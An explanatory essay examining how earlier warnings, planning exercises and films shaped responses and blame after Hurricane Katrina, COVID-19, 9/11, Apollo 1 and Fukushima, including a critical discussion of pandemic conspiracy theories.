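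The Hurricane Pam planning exercise had the same problem on a much smaller budget. After Hurricane Georges turned away from New Orleans at the last moment in September 1998, Louisiana's emergency planners began to consider what a direct hit would have done. They asked FEMA for money in August 2000 and got no reply. FEMA's next director, Joe Allbaugh, took up the idea in 2001, but the agency moved staff to homeland security after the September 11 attacks, and work on the exercise became intermittent. When money arrived in 2004, the state had to spend it by the end of September. A follow-up session planned for that month didn't go ahead because FEMA couldn't find $15,000 for travel. The Senate's *Hurricane Pam* also faults Louisiana for not covering such small sums itself.

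Eric Tolbert, then FEMA's head of response, remembered the tsunami of December 2004 as the turning point. His director, Michael Brown, came back from Asia "obsessed with catastrophic events", and Tolbert told him that a hurricane in New Orleans might kill more people. The tsunami thus did more to interest Brown in the plan than years of warnings about the United States.

The missing buses are the clearest example of a warning that officials understood but did not act on. In 2002 a retired city emergency official told the *Times-Picayune* that New Orleans had perhaps 500 buses holding 40 people each, enough for 20,000 people at a time. In July 2005, at another Pam workshop, the city's emergency chief admitted that he lacked qualified drivers. Participants agreed that agencies should have 600 buses and 1,200 drivers ready 50 hours before a storm. In their notes, they described transport planning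 as "less than 10% done". When Katrina struck a month later, no level of government had arranged the buses.

Near misses had mixed effects. Georges alarmed the planners, but residents spent six hours in traffic to reach Baton Rouge, 80 miles away, for a storm that went elsewhere. The sociologist Shirley Laska told the reporters that people in New Orleans tended to be sceptical and that false alarms made this worse, although the general effect of false alarms on later evacuations is disputed. Even without false alarms, officials had a reason to wait, because the area needed 72 to 84 hours to evacuate and forecasters could not predict landfall accurately more than 24 hours ahead. An unnecessary evacuation cost between $1 million and $50 million per mile of coast.

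The unfinished plan was still of some use. As Katrina approached, copies circulated throughout FEMA, and a briefing on 27 August said that the real storm would be worse than the one in the exercise. Rescuers followed Pam's "lily-pad" method, in which boats and helicopters first drop people on the nearest high ground and other teams then collect them. This saved thousands of people from the water, but some were then stranded on high ground for days without food or water because there was no ground transport to collect them.

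### "I don't think anybody anticipated the breach"

On 1 September, with thousands of people still stranded, President George W. Bush told ABC, "I don't think anybody anticipated the breach of the levees." Journalists were able to point to earlier warnings right away. That day Democracy Now! interviewed Fischetti and McQuaid. The next day the Los Angeles Times ran *A warning sent but left unheeded*, which praised "Washing Away" and quoted its statement that a major hurricane was "a matter of when, not if". By 4 September readers could find the three-year-old series on the *Times-Picayune*'s hurricane website, near links for tracing missing persons. The newspaper published an open letter to Bush that day calling for the dismissal of every FEMA official.

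Taken literally, Bush's statement was closer to the truth than most of his critics acknowledged. The published warnings were mainly about water coming over the levees, and officials who urged residents to leave had not told them that the walls might break. The Associated Press obtained video of a briefing given to Bush the day before landfall and reported that officials had warned him of a breach. It later clarified that they had warned him of overtopping.

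The claim that nobody anticipated a levee breach was too strong. Tolbert told Senate investigators that emergency managers had known for years of a "New Orleans scenario" in which water either washed over the levees or broke through them. A Homeland Security memo raising the possibility of levee failure also reached the White House early on the morning of the storm. Whether the levees were overtopped or breached mattered far more to engineers than to stranded residents, because either kind of flood would have required the same boats, buses and shelters. Bush later said he had been referring to the relief people felt after the storm passed, when the city seemed to have escaped.

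Officials also argued about who had known of Hurricane Pam. Brown told reporters he was "almost sure" the report on it had not reached the White House, according to the Sun Journal (2005). He may have been right, but General John Gordon, a deputy national security adviser, had reported to the White House on the same danger after a detailed briefing in New Orleans in November 2003. The exercise also became part of the argument between Washington and Louisiana, CBS News reported. White House officials complained that state and city leaders had not given FEMA full control of the relief effort, but the Pam plan expected the federal government to act without waiting for a request.

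The House committee reported in February 2006. All eleven members who signed the report were Republicans, but they rejected surprise as an excuse for a Republican administration. "This crisis was not only predictable, it was predicted," they wrote. They thought officials had the information and did too little with it, so they called Katrina a failure of initiative, in deliberate contrast to the 9/11 Commission's finding of a failure of imagination. According to The New York Sun's *House Report Slams Katrina Disaster Preparation*, the committee thought the federal government's largest single failure was that it didn't recognise Katrina's likely consequences as the storm approached. If it had, aid might have arrived several days earlier.

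The committee was not always consistent with its slogan, because it also wrote in its summary that no one anticipated the degree of destruction, "even though many could and should have". Some officials plainly had, since FEMA predicted in its own slides that the disaster would be worse than Pam. Perhaps the committee meant that nobody with the power to send the buses had grasped the prediction.

### Blame and approval

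Most Americans thought the authorities should have been ready, but they did not agree on whom to blame. In an ABC News–Washington Post poll on 2 September, two-thirds said the federal government should have been better prepared, and three-quarters said the same of state and local governments. A few days later Gallup asked who was most responsible for the problems in New Orleans. Thirteen per cent named Bush, 18 per cent federal agencies and 25 per cent state and local officials, but 38 per cent said nobody was really to blame. The Pew Research Center found that 67 per cent thought Bush could have done more to speed up relief. It also found that two-thirds of black respondents believed help would have come faster if most victims had been white, while 77 per cent of white respondents disagreed.

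Bush's approval rating fell less sharply after Katrina than one would expect from accounts of his presidency, which often treat the hurricane as the point at which he lost the public. Gallup measured it at 40 per cent in the week before landfall and between 40 and 46 per cent throughout September. Pew recorded a drop from 44 per cent in July to 40 in early September. The war in Iraq and high petrol prices were also hurting him, so it's hard to say how much of the later decline was due to the hurricane, let alone to the predictions of it.

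### New laws and higher walls

Brown resigned on 12 September 2005. At the end of September 2006 Congress passed the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act, which gave FEMA more independence within the Department of Homeland Security and required its head to have experience of managing emergencies. Congress added that requirement in response to Brown, who had come to the agency from an association of horse breeders, and "Washing Away" had little influence on it.

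The levee spending followed the old warnings more closely. Congress provided about $14.5 billion for a new system of walls, gates and pumps. The Corps built a surge barrier nearly two miles long across the funnel that had worried Butler. It also closed the Mississippi River–Gulf Outlet, a shipping channel that critics in 2002 had compared to a shotgun pointed at the city. But the new system had a lower official target than the old one. The Lens' *New Orleans' flood protection system* (2014) explains that the 1965 law required protection against the most severe storm "reasonably characteristic of the region", which the Corps expected about once in 200 years. After Katrina, Congress told the Corps to build for a flood with a 1 per cent chance of occurring each year, the level that federal flood insurance uses. Over a 30-year mortgage, a flood of that size has a 26 per cent chance of occurring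 at least once, compared with 14 per cent for a 200-year flood.

The comparison exaggerates the change, because the old figures were based on outdated calculations and the new walls are much stronger. Still, critics told The Lens that the purpose had shifted from protecting lives to protecting property. If Congress had learned from the predictions to prepare for the worst case, it would probably have chosen a higher standard.

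### Did foreknowledge change how much people cared, or whom they blamed?

Katrina would have caused enormous concern without any predictions. Television showed people dying outside the city's convention centre, and viewers didn't need to have read a newspaper series to be appalled. An earlier flood had also led to a large levee programme. Congress authorised the original system in 1965, within weeks of Hurricane Betsy, and no famous prediction explains that decision.

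The predictions may have briefly made the disaster seem larger than it was. In the first week of September, Nagin suggested that 10,000 people might be dead, and FEMA sent 25,000 body bags to Louisiana. The Red Cross had given 25,000 as the low end of its range in 2002. The match could be a coincidence. Nobody could count the dead while much of the city was under water, so officials had reason to fear the worst even without the predictions.

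There is better evidence that the predictions affected whom people blamed. A hurricane is the standard example of a disaster that is nobody's fault, and 38 per cent of Gallup's respondents still saw Katrina that way. "Washing Away" and Hurricane Pam gave reporters and investigators dated documents, so they could ask what each agency had known and when. The House committee built its main conclusion on that record. Without it, the delays would still have been a scandal, but officials could more easily have blamed them on an unimaginable storm.

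The same familiar story may have protected the Corps from blame for a while. Many people had heard that a big enough hurricane would send the lake over the levees, and in the first days the Corps's commander said the storm had exceeded what the system was built for. That explanation fitted the predictions and suggested that the only mistake was building for too small a storm. Engineers had to examine the soil and the broken walls to show that the canal floodwalls should have held. The Corps later acknowledged its failure, but by then the public had been arguing about FEMA, the mayor, the governor and the president for months.

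## How did earlier pandemic warnings and films affect the response to COVID-19?

By the end of 2019, intelligence agencies, universities and charitable foundations had been warning of a pandemic for years. These warnings concerned everyone, unlike those about New Orleans, which concerned one city and one kind of storm. A carefully researched film, *Contagion*, had also depicted a pandemic. When a new coronavirus spread from the Chinese city of Wuhan in January 2020, people already had a story to compare it with.

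### Who had heard the warnings

In January 2019, US intelligence agencies told Congress in their annual public threat review that the world remained vulnerable to a flu pandemic or another large outbreak that could kill on a massive scale. Probably few people outside government noticed the passage, because it was short and most of the document dealt with rival states and weapons. Later that year, the White House's own economists estimated that a flu pandemic could cost the United States $413 billion to $3.79 trillion and, at worst, kill more than half a million people.

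Microsoft founder Bill Gates reached a far larger audience with a talk at the TED conference in March 2015, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. He said that if anything killed more than ten million people in the next few decades, it would most likely be a highly infectious virus rather than a war. Millions of people watched the talk online before 2020. The much larger totals in later news stories include people who looked it up after the pandemic began.

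The Global Health Security Index came out in October 2019, so hardly anybody outside public health had time to hear of it before the pandemic. In it, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation in Washington, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security scored 195 countries on their readiness for epidemics. The average was about 40 out of 100, and they concluded that no country was fully prepared. The United States ranked first with 83.5. On 26 February 2020 President Donald Trump held up the ranking at a press conference as evidence that the country was ready, although the report was meant as a warning. The United States went on to report more COVID-19 deaths than any other country.

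The Crimson Contagion exercise came closer to the real event. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran it over four days in August 2019, after several months of preparatory meetings. In the scenario, described in HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), tourists catch a new strain of bird flu in China and carry it home by plane, and doctors find the first American case in Chicago. The exercise began 47 days after that point in the scenario, when its forecasters expected 110 million Americans to fall ill and 586,000 to die. COVID-19 eventually killed more than a million Americans.

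Nineteen federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 87 hospitals and the White House National Security Council took part in the exercise. The City of Chicago (2019) described it to the local Board of Health in a September presentation. Robert Kadlec, the HHS assistant secretary who directed it, told a House subcommittee about it on 4 December in his testimony, *Flu Season* (Kadlec, 2019). But HHS restricted the full report to people with a "need to know", and most Americans who heard of the exercise learned of it from the *New York Times* in March 2020.

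Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Event 201* describes a pandemic exercise held at a New York hotel on 18 October 2019. For three and a half hours, 15 leaders from business, government and public health discussed how to respond to a fictional coronavirus, with pre-recorded news broadcasts between discussions. The World Economic Forum and the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation co-hosted the event. Nearly 130 invited guests watched in the room. Anyone could watch the live stream, but such events mainly interest people in the field.

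Apart from Gates's talk, these warnings had mostly reached people who worked on epidemics or would have to manage one. They can't have much affected what the general public expected, but anyone could look them up once the pandemic began.

### *Contagion*

Many more people knew *Contagion*, Steven Soderbergh's 2011 thriller, in which a virus from Asia spreads by touch and kills 26 million people. Soderbergh and his screenwriter, Scott Z. Burns, consulted epidemiologists, including Ian Lipkin of Columbia University, who helped them base the virus partly on Nipah, a real virus that bats carry. Michael Shamberg, a producer, told BuzzFeed News (as quoted by 9to5Mac) that it was "very deliberately designed to be a cautionary film". Its characters talk about social distancing, and a blogger profits from promoting a herbal remedy.

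In December 2019 *Contagion* ranked 270th among the older films in the Warner Bros. catalogue. By early March it ranked second for the year to date, behind the Harry Potter films, as Sperling reported for the *New York Times* in *'Contagion,' Steven Soderbergh’s 2011 thriller, is climbing up the charts* (2020). *New ways*, an essay on pandemics in science fiction, notes that e-book sales of *The Eyes of Darkness*, a 1981 novel by Dean Koontz with a virus called "Wuhan-400", rose by more than 3,000 per cent in three weeks. Doherty and Giordano (2020), in *What we may learn*, cite a 4,900 per cent rise in internet users' interest in pandemic films. Percentages like these can be large when initial interest was low, and a ranking doesn't show how many people watched.

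As with *The China Syndrome*, much of the viewing came after the real event had started, so it was partly a result of public concern. The director Barry Jenkins, who had already seen *Contagion*, watched it again to see how well it would "line up" with the news, and told Sperling that it scared him. Some of the Italians interviewed for *Catharsis Through Cinema*, a study of people who watched such films during lockdown, had come across them by chance and were startled to recognise their own lives. *Contagion* probably made some viewers more alarmed, but many of them chose it because they were already worried. Burns told Sperling that one person had asked him whether a trip to Hong Kong would be safe, and that it alarmed him that anyone would ask a screenwriter instead of a doctor.

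Politicians seldom name a film as a reason for a decision, but Matt Hancock, then Britain's health secretary, did so in February 2021. He told the radio station LBC that *Contagion* had made him aware of how fiercely people would compete for a vaccine, and that he had pushed for a large order early on. He added that the film was not his main source of advice. British officials had other good reasons to order early, so the film may have made little difference.

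### Did fans of frightening films cope better?

Films might also help by giving people practice at being afraid. *Pandemic practice* (Scrivner, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) tested this idea by surveying 322 Americans through the survey site Prolific in April 2020 and analysing 310 of their responses. Participants rated how much they liked different film genres and reported how many pandemic films they had seen. The study grouped zombie, apocalyptic and alien-invasion films as "prepper" genres because all three show society breaking down.

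Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how much they agreed with statements about how they were coping. Some statements measured distress, such as sleeping badly, and others measured what the researchers call positive resilience, such as finding life meaningful during the pandemic. Five more statements were about how well prepared people had been.

Horror fans reported less distress than other people after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, income, personality and general enjoyment of films, but they did not report more positive resilience or feel better prepared. Fans of the prepper genres reported less distress and more preparedness, but the differences were small. Each extra point of liking for these genres was associated with 0.11 points less distress and 0.11 points more preparedness, so the keenest fans and the least interested people would differ by less than one point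 on each measure. The p-values, 0.030 for distress and 0.014 for preparedness, are not strong evidence in a study that tests several genres against several outcomes.

The 73 people who had seen several pandemic films also felt significantly more prepared than the 72 who had never seen one. But people who had seen many such films scored higher on morbid curiosity, a tendency to seek information about dangerous things. Each additional point on the morbid curiosity scale was associated with 0.20 points more positive resilience, though not with less distress or more preparedness. Some of the films' apparent benefits may therefore come from the kind of person who watches them.

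Scrivner acknowledged in Nautilus' *Horror Fans Have More Fun During a Pandemic* (2020) that the study couldn't establish causation. The study also relied on people's own accounts of how prepared they were. Dolan reported in *Horror fandom linked to reduced psychological distress amid the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) that the team had only recently begun to study whether horror fans were better at wearing masks and keeping their distance. Without that information, horror fans' lower distress is hard to interpret, because they may have learned to manage fear or may have taken the virus less seriously.

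### Crimson Contagion as evidence of negligence

On 19 March 2020 Trump said that nobody had known there would be a pandemic of this size. The same day the *New York Times* published its account of the Crimson Contagion exercise. The article's main charge, as HuffPost summarised it, was that the exercise had shown the country to be unprepared and the administration had then done little about it. Trump's position resembled Bush's after the levee remark, but was worse in one respect, because Trump's own National Security Council had taken part in the exercise.

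HHS's findings closely resembled what happened the following spring. HHS found that the United States couldn't make enough masks, needles or medicines, and that other countries would be competing for the same supplies. HHS was supposed to lead the response but had no power to direct other departments, and it would need more than $10 billion immediately. States did not know how to request equipment from Washington, and participants were confused when schools closed at different times.

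The Crimson Contagion scenario was wrong about the virus, however. It involved an influenza strain for which the government already had a partly effective vaccine in storage and antiviral drugs that worked. The summary of findings mentions diagnostic tests only in passing, although a shortage of tests was among the first serious failures of the real response. The exercise had still raised the problem. A Connecticut newspaper report carried by Government Technology describes officials in the scenario who know the virus has arrived but can't tell how many people have it, because there has been too little testing. Dozens of people from the state's health department took part in the exercise, and many of them later led its response to COVID-19.

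The charge of negligence also has to account for how little time the government had. HHS completed the report in January 2020, five months after the exercise, and no government could have rebuilt the country's mask industry in that time, though officials could have started buying masks in January and February. They may have hesitated for other reasons, including an old dispute about whether health agencies had exaggerated the 2009 influenza pandemic. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry later examined how Britain, too, had planned mainly for influenza.

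Kadlec was a government insider whose office had run the exercise and was responsible for preparedness. In a covering letter dated 9 December 2019, he wrote that the participants had shown "a national commitment to excellence that will translate into lives saved".

### The experts' claim to authority

People who had issued warnings could cite them as credentials. In the third week of January, Global Health NOW's *What to Watch for in the Coronavirus Outbreak* (2020) reported that the spread of the virus "wasn't entirely a surprise" to the researchers behind Event 201. The newsletter is published by the Johns Hopkins school of public health, to which those researchers belonged. On 5 February Jennifer Nuzzo, an epidemiologist who worked with them at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, testified at the first open congressional hearing on the virus (*Center for Health Security expert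 Dr. Jennifer Nuzzo testifies*, 2020). She had a long record in the field, and Congress might well have invited her even without the earlier warnings.

Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise* (2020), issued on 24 January, responded to people asking whether the exercise, Event 201, had predicted the outbreak. The centre wrote that it had not, and that nobody should conclude that the new virus would kill 65 million people, the toll in the scenario. This denial was compatible with the centre's earlier warning, because coronaviruses had caused dangerous outbreaks in 2003 and 2012, and experts could reasonably expect another without knowing when. But the centre was benefiting from its foresight while denying that it had made a forecast, and people who already distrusted it could easily take this as a sign that it was hiding something.

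### Event 201 as supposed proof of a plot

Event 201 looked like ideal evidence to anyone who believed that powerful people had planned the pandemic. It featured a coronavirus and mock news broadcasts, and Gates's foundation had helped to host it. The players included the head of China's disease control agency and a former deputy director of the CIA. It took place about ten weeks before the first public reports from Wuhan.

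All of this is easy to explain innocently. The organisers wanted a plausible disease, so they chose a type of virus that had recently caused two deadly outbreaks. They wanted influential people to take part because the exercise was meant to educate them. They also broadcast it to the public and published recommendations afterwards, which people secretly planning a pandemic would be unlikely to do. The centre lists three earlier exercises of the same kind. Smallpox has not returned since the two that simulated smallpox attacks, Dark Winter in 2001 and Atlantic Storm in 2005.

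Both the exercise and the film included the spread of false stories in their fictional pandemics. LittleSis' *Event 201* describes social media in the exercise's scenario as "rampant with rumors and misinformation", and *Contagion* has a dishonest blogger. False stories still spread about their writers. Sperling reports that some people accused Burns, who wrote the film, of belonging to the Illuminati, an imaginary secret society said to rule the world.

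Surveys found that a large minority of Americans were open to the idea that the pandemic was a plot. In March 2020 the political scientist Joseph Uscinski and his colleagues found that 31 per cent agreed that powerful people had purposely created and released the virus. In June, after the video *Plandemic* had spread the idea to millions, the Pew Research Center found that 71 per cent had heard the theory that the outbreak was planned. Five per cent of all adults said it was definitely true and another 20 per cent said it was probably true. A Yahoo News–YouGov survey in May found that 28 per cent believed Bill Gates wanted to use vaccination to put microchips in people.

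The figures aren't comparable, because the questions differed and people are often more likely to agree with a statement than to volunteer it. None of the three surveys included a question about Event 201, so they can't be used to estimate how many people the exercise convinced of a plot. Uscinski's survey came before *Plandemic*, so belief in a plot evidently didn't depend on that video. Gates's 2015 warning may have led some people to trust him more and others to suspect him more, depending on what they already thought of him.

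### Predictive programming and the Baltimore bridge

Some conspiracy theorists explain such matches by what they call predictive programming, the idea that the people who secretly plan disasters announce them beforehand in films and television programmes. Some say that this makes the public accept the disaster more calmly. Gizmodo's *Obama Telegraphs His Punches* mentions another supposed motive, that the planners get a thrill from showing what they are about to do. The posts about *White Noise* after the East Palestine derailment also used the idea of predictive programming.

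On 26 March 2024, the container ship *Dali* lost power and struck a pillar of the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. The bridge collapsed, and six people died. Within hours, people were linking the collapse to *Leave the World Behind*, a 2023 Netflix film about a mysterious cyberattack, in which a large ship runs aground on a crowded beach. Barack and Michelle Obama were among its producers. Fox News quoted a user who put a picture of the film's ship beside one of the *Dali* and asked, "Was this predictive programming?"

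The film *Leave the World Behind* and the Baltimore bridge collapse both involve a large ship that is out of control. But in the film no ship hits a bridge and no bridge collapses, as Abels (2024) points out in *No, the movie “Leave the World Behind” didn’t predict the Baltimore bridge*. Officials found no sign of a cyberattack in Baltimore, and in November 2025 the NTSB traced the ship's loss of power to a loose wire. A fake image then made the resemblance seem closer. It showed a man looking out at the ruined bridge and was widely shared, but it never appeared in the film, according to Full Fact's *Baltimore bridge collapse not depicted in 2023 Netflix film* (2024).

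Accidents of this kind are also more common than most people realise. An international shipping association counted 35 major bridge collapses caused by ships or barges between 1960 and 2015, about one every year and a half. A film about a general breakdown will show many kinds of accident, and any of them may later resemble a real event. In *Leave the World Behind*, self-driving Teslas also pile up on a road, and viewers connected that scene with a real Tesla recall. The director said the two were unrelated.

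Believers in predictive programming can call any mismatch between a film and a disaster a disguised hint, so no mismatch can refute the theory. They also pick the film after the disaster. The theory would be worth taking seriously if they named a film in advance, said which disaster would follow and were right more often than chance. Their error resembles hindsight bias, except that they also accuse people. The accusations can harm those who issue real warnings, because believers look for documented forecasts.

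### How long the attention lasted

Kadlec testified in December 2019 that most US funding for preparedness had come from emergency funds that Congress voted after outbreaks such as bird flu in 2005, Ebola in 2014 and Zika in 2016, with the rest coming from regular budgets. He hoped that a 2019 law authorising annual funding would make funding less haphazard.

COVID-19 produced the same pattern on a much larger scale. Congress spent trillions of dollars on the emergency. The White House proposed a further $65 billion in September 2021 to prepare for future pandemics and asked for $88 billion over five years in 2022, but Congress provided neither sum. It did create a permanent White House office for pandemic policy at the end of 2022. But the main provisions of the 2019 law expired in September 2023, and that November the senior Democrat on a House committee was still urging colleagues to renew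 it, according to BIO, the biotechnology industry's trade association.

Public concern had fallen by then. In July 2020, 67 per cent of Americans told Pew that the coronavirus was a major threat to the health of the population, but by February 2024 that share was 20 per cent. Much of the drop was reasonable, because vaccines and previous infections had made the disease less dangerous for most people. They may still have worried about a future virus, but the drop in concern would have made it easier to put off spending on preparations for one.

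By 2025 the government was cutting some of this work. In May HHS cancelled awards to Moderna of up to $766 million for vaccines against pandemic influenza, including bird flu, the disease in Crimson Contagion. In August it announced it was winding down 22 projects on vaccines using the same mRNA technology, worth nearly $500 million. HHS said it doubted the safety and effectiveness of these vaccines, a view many scientists rejected. Forgetfulness can't explain these decisions, which came after the pandemic had left many voters and officials hostile to the vaccines that ended its worst phase.

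In May 2025, the member states of the World Health Organization adopted an agreement on preventing and handling pandemics, after more than three years of negotiation. The United States had stayed out of the final talks, and it left the organisation in January 2026.

The experts who had warned of a pandemic were right about the danger and about many of the shortages. As a result, politicians in the United States were willing for two or three years to consider large permanent spending, but the experts did not get most of what they asked for.

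## What do inquiries mean when they blame a "failure of imagination"?

In May 2002 Condoleezza Rice, President George W. Bush's national security adviser, said she didn't think anybody could have predicted that terrorists would fly an airliner into the World Trade Center. Two years later she told the 9/11 Commission that she should have said "I could not have imagined" it, because colleagues had since told her about reports of such plots from 1998 and 1999. Bush later made a similar claim about the New Orleans levees, and Trump made one about the pandemic.

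When inquiries blame a "failure of imagination", they mean that those responsible did not conceive of the kind of disaster that occurred. Rice's correction shows the problem with this explanation, because some people in her own government had conceived of it. The 9/11 Commission still concluded in 2004 that the most important failure was one of imagination, though *Foresight-and Hindsight*, the chapter of its report that makes this argument, also names failures of policy, capabilities and management.

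### What officials had imagined before September 11

According to the 9/11 Commission, officials had not grasped the scale of the threat from al Qaeda, which had killed fewer than 50 Americans before the attacks. Presidents Clinton and Bush both knew the group was dangerous, but their senior officials never settled whether it was a nastier version of ordinary terrorism or something new. A week before the attacks, Richard Clarke, the White House's counter-terrorism coordinator, asked National Security Adviser Condoleezza Rice to imagine the day after a strike, and even he wrote of hundreds of dead Americans. The attacks killed nearly 3,000 people.

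The public knew much less. As far as the Commission could tell, no American polling organisation asked about terrorism in a major national survey in 2000 or the first eight months of 2001. The Commission thought that if the government had told people what it knew about al Qaeda, public opinion might have been different and a president might have had more options. Nobody can test that, and the example of New Orleans, where the newspaper had told people a great deal, isn't encouraging.

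But many people had thought of using aircraft as weapons. In 1994 Algerian hijackers seized an airliner that they may have meant to crash into the Eiffel Tower. In 1995 a suspect in the Philippines told authorities he and an accomplice had discussed flying a plane into the CIA's headquarters. In August 1998 American intelligence agencies heard that a group of Libyans hoped to crash a plane into the World Trade Center, but couldn't corroborate it. That year Clarke ran a paper exercise in which terrorists filled a small jet with explosives and flew it towards Washington. Pentagon officials said they could send up fighters but had no procedure for getting the president's orders on what the pilots could do. NORAD, the North American air defence command, considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner from overseas hit the Pentagon. Its planners dropped the idea because they thought it was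 unrealistic and would distract from their main subject, a war in Korea.

The best-selling novelist Tom Clancy had also imagined such an attack. At the end of his *Debt of Honor* (1994), a Japanese airline pilot crashes a Boeing 747 into the Capitol, killing the president and most of Congress. Clarke told the 9/11 Commission that he knew of the danger from aircraft more from Clancy's novels than from intelligence agencies' warnings. The Commission does not name *Debt of Honor*, but it is the obvious candidate. Fiction had therefore alerted an official responsible for such threats, but he did not, or could not, get the government to improve its defences against hijackers.

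Aviation security experts were also used to a different kind of hijacking. In August 1999, intelligence analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration listed a "suicide hijacking operation" among al Qaeda's options. They judged it unlikely because hijackers who killed themselves could not bargain for the release of prisoners.

### Making imagination routine

The 9/11 Commission wanted the government to find a way of "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination". It had in mind a method that intelligence analysts developed in the decades after Pearl Harbor. Analysts think about how an enemy might launch a surprise attack, identify signs of the most dangerous possibilities, and collect intelligence on those signs where they can. The government then prepares defences or at least arranges to get an earlier warning.

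The Commission considered how this would have applied to airliners. A "red team", a group that analyses a problem from the enemy's side, would soon have noticed that al Qaeda needed someone who was willing to die and able to fly a large jet. Flight training would then have been a sign to watch for. In July 2001 an FBI report from Arizona described possible terrorists taking an interest in aircraft training. In August agents arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, whose behaviour at a Minnesota flight school had aroused suspicion, and the CIA's leaders received a briefing headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". Nobody connected the flight training with a suicide hijacking, because nobody had done this analysis.

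On this account, imagination is mostly the dull work of following an idea through. But the method doesn't tell officials which ideas to follow. Clarke testified that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one speculative theory among tens or even hundreds of thousands of reported threats. The Commission already knew which threat had come true when it chose its example, though it had begun the chapter by cautioning itself about hindsight. Ten years later, its chair and vice-chair, Kean and Hamilton, put imagination first in the chapter on future policy in *Reflections on the Tenth Anniversary of The 9/11 Commission Report*.

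### Did Frank Borman say it?

Many people associate the phrase with an earlier disaster, the Apollo 1 spacecraft fire of 27 January 1967, which killed the astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee during a rehearsal on the launch pad. In a popular version of what followed, which comes from the 1998 HBO television drama *From the Earth to the Moon*, a senator asks Frank Borman, an astronaut on the review board, what caused the fire, and he answers, "A failure of imagination."

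In the transcript of the Senate hearing kept by NASA, Borman says more plainly that "we overlooked the potential hazard of combustibles, pure oxygen and an ignition source." *Space*, a 1967 Time article on the board's findings, quotes him in similar words. So the scriptwriters probably wrote the famous phrase, though Borman testified at length and may have said something close to it at another point.

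The drama represented Borman's meaning fairly. He told the senators that NASA had more than 3,000 hours of experience with pure oxygen and that he breathed it himself whenever he flew his jet. J. Leland Atwood, president of the company that built the spacecraft, told Time that danger in a test without fuel would have been "a little bit beyond my comprehension". Yet the crew had complained the previous August about the amount of flammable material in the cabin. NASA knew that a spacecraft could burn, but it did not treat this test as hazardous because the rocket had no fuel in it.

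The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke had already used the phrase in *Profiles of the Future* (1962), where he described two ways in which forecasters go wrong. In a failure of imagination, the vital facts are still undiscovered and the forecaster doesn't allow for them. In a failure of nerve, the forecaster has the facts but won't accept what they imply. By those definitions, the FAA's analysts came closer to a failure of nerve.

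### Fukushima's 15.7-metre estimate

The earthquake of 11 March 2011 sent a tsunami about 14 or 15 metres high into the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan. The water knocked out the power for cooling, and three reactors melted down. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), said the tsunami exceeded anything it had assumed when designing the plant.

That August TEPCO disclosed that its own staff had calculated something very similar. According to Japan Press Weekly (2011), a news service close to the Japanese Communist Party, the company estimated in 2008 that a magnitude 8.3 earthquake off Fukushima would cause tsunamis of 8.4 to 15.7 metres, while its official assumption was about six metres. Managers asked a committee of engineers to study the matter further instead of starting work on defences.

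Outsiders had also warned of the danger. In June 2009 Yukinobu Okamura, a tsunami expert at a government institute, demanded to know why a panel on nuclear regulation had ignored evidence of a huge ninth-century tsunami on the same coast. On 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami struck, TEPCO showed its high estimates to the regulator at a polite meeting that lasted 30 or 40 minutes.

In July 2012, an independent commission set up by Japan's parliament called the Fukushima nuclear accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" that the plant's operator and the authorities could and should have foreseen and prevented. It mainly blamed collusion between the operator and its regulators. Its chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, also blamed Japanese habits such as reluctance to question authority. The political scientist Gerald Curtis objected that blaming a culture lets individuals escape responsibility.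 Critics usually make the same complaint about blaming a failure of imagination.

Japan's criminal courts were more lenient. They acquitted TEPCO's former executives, and the Supreme Court made the acquittals final in 2025. The judges didn't consider the 2008 estimate reliable enough to have obliged the executives to shut the plant down. Requiring a shutdown takes stronger evidence than requiring a lesser precaution. Down the coast, the owners of the Tokai No. 2 plant had responded to a new tsunami estimate by raising the wall around its seawater pumps. The work was unfinished when the tsunami hit, but enough of the pumps survived to keep the reactor cool.

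### Britain's wrong pandemic

Baroness Hallett, a retired judge, chairs the public inquiry into Britain's handling of COVID-19. When she published her first report, she said the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic" (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Statement by the Chair on the Module 1 Report*, 2024). Officials had planned for influenza. She accepted that influenza was, and still is, the largest predictable risk of its kind, but criticised them for planning for almost nothing else.

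*Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) traces the mistake to the government's confidential risk assessments, which reduced each group of risks to one "reasonable worst-case scenario". The 2019 edition assumed 820,000 deaths and illness in half the population for pandemic influenza, but only 200 deaths and 2,000 people ill for any other new infectious disease. The health department had based the smaller scenario on the 2002–2003 outbreak of SARS, another coronavirus.

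By June 2023 COVID-19 had killed more than 225,000 people in the United Kingdom, over a thousand times the figure in the scenario for a new disease and a little more than a quarter of the figure in the scenario for influenza. British officials had imagined a new coronavirus and, separately, a catastrophe bigger than COVID-19, but they had not imagined a new coronavirus causing a catastrophe. The expert committee behind the new-disease scenario had cautioned that it could not estimate how bad such a disease might be.

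The influenza plan was also a poor guide. Planners assumed widespread infection was inevitable and prepared to cope with the sick and the dead. They gave little thought to stopping the spread, so Britain had no system of testing, contact tracing and isolation that it could expand quickly. The government had never properly tested its 2011 pandemic strategy and dropped it almost at once. Risk assessments from 2008 to 2019 referred to a national plan for SARS, but the government could not produce it when Hallett asked, and she doubts that it ever existed.

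Several witnesses told her that COVID-19 was a "black swan", an event nobody could have foreseen. She disagreed and called the failure to prepare for a coronavirus pandemic a fundamental error, according to The Herald's *How well prepared was the UK to cope with a pandemic?*. One of her expert witnesses had described such a pandemic as a "reasonable bet" before 2020. But she agreed with her experts that nobody could reasonably expect a country to be fully prepared for an unknown disease on this scale.

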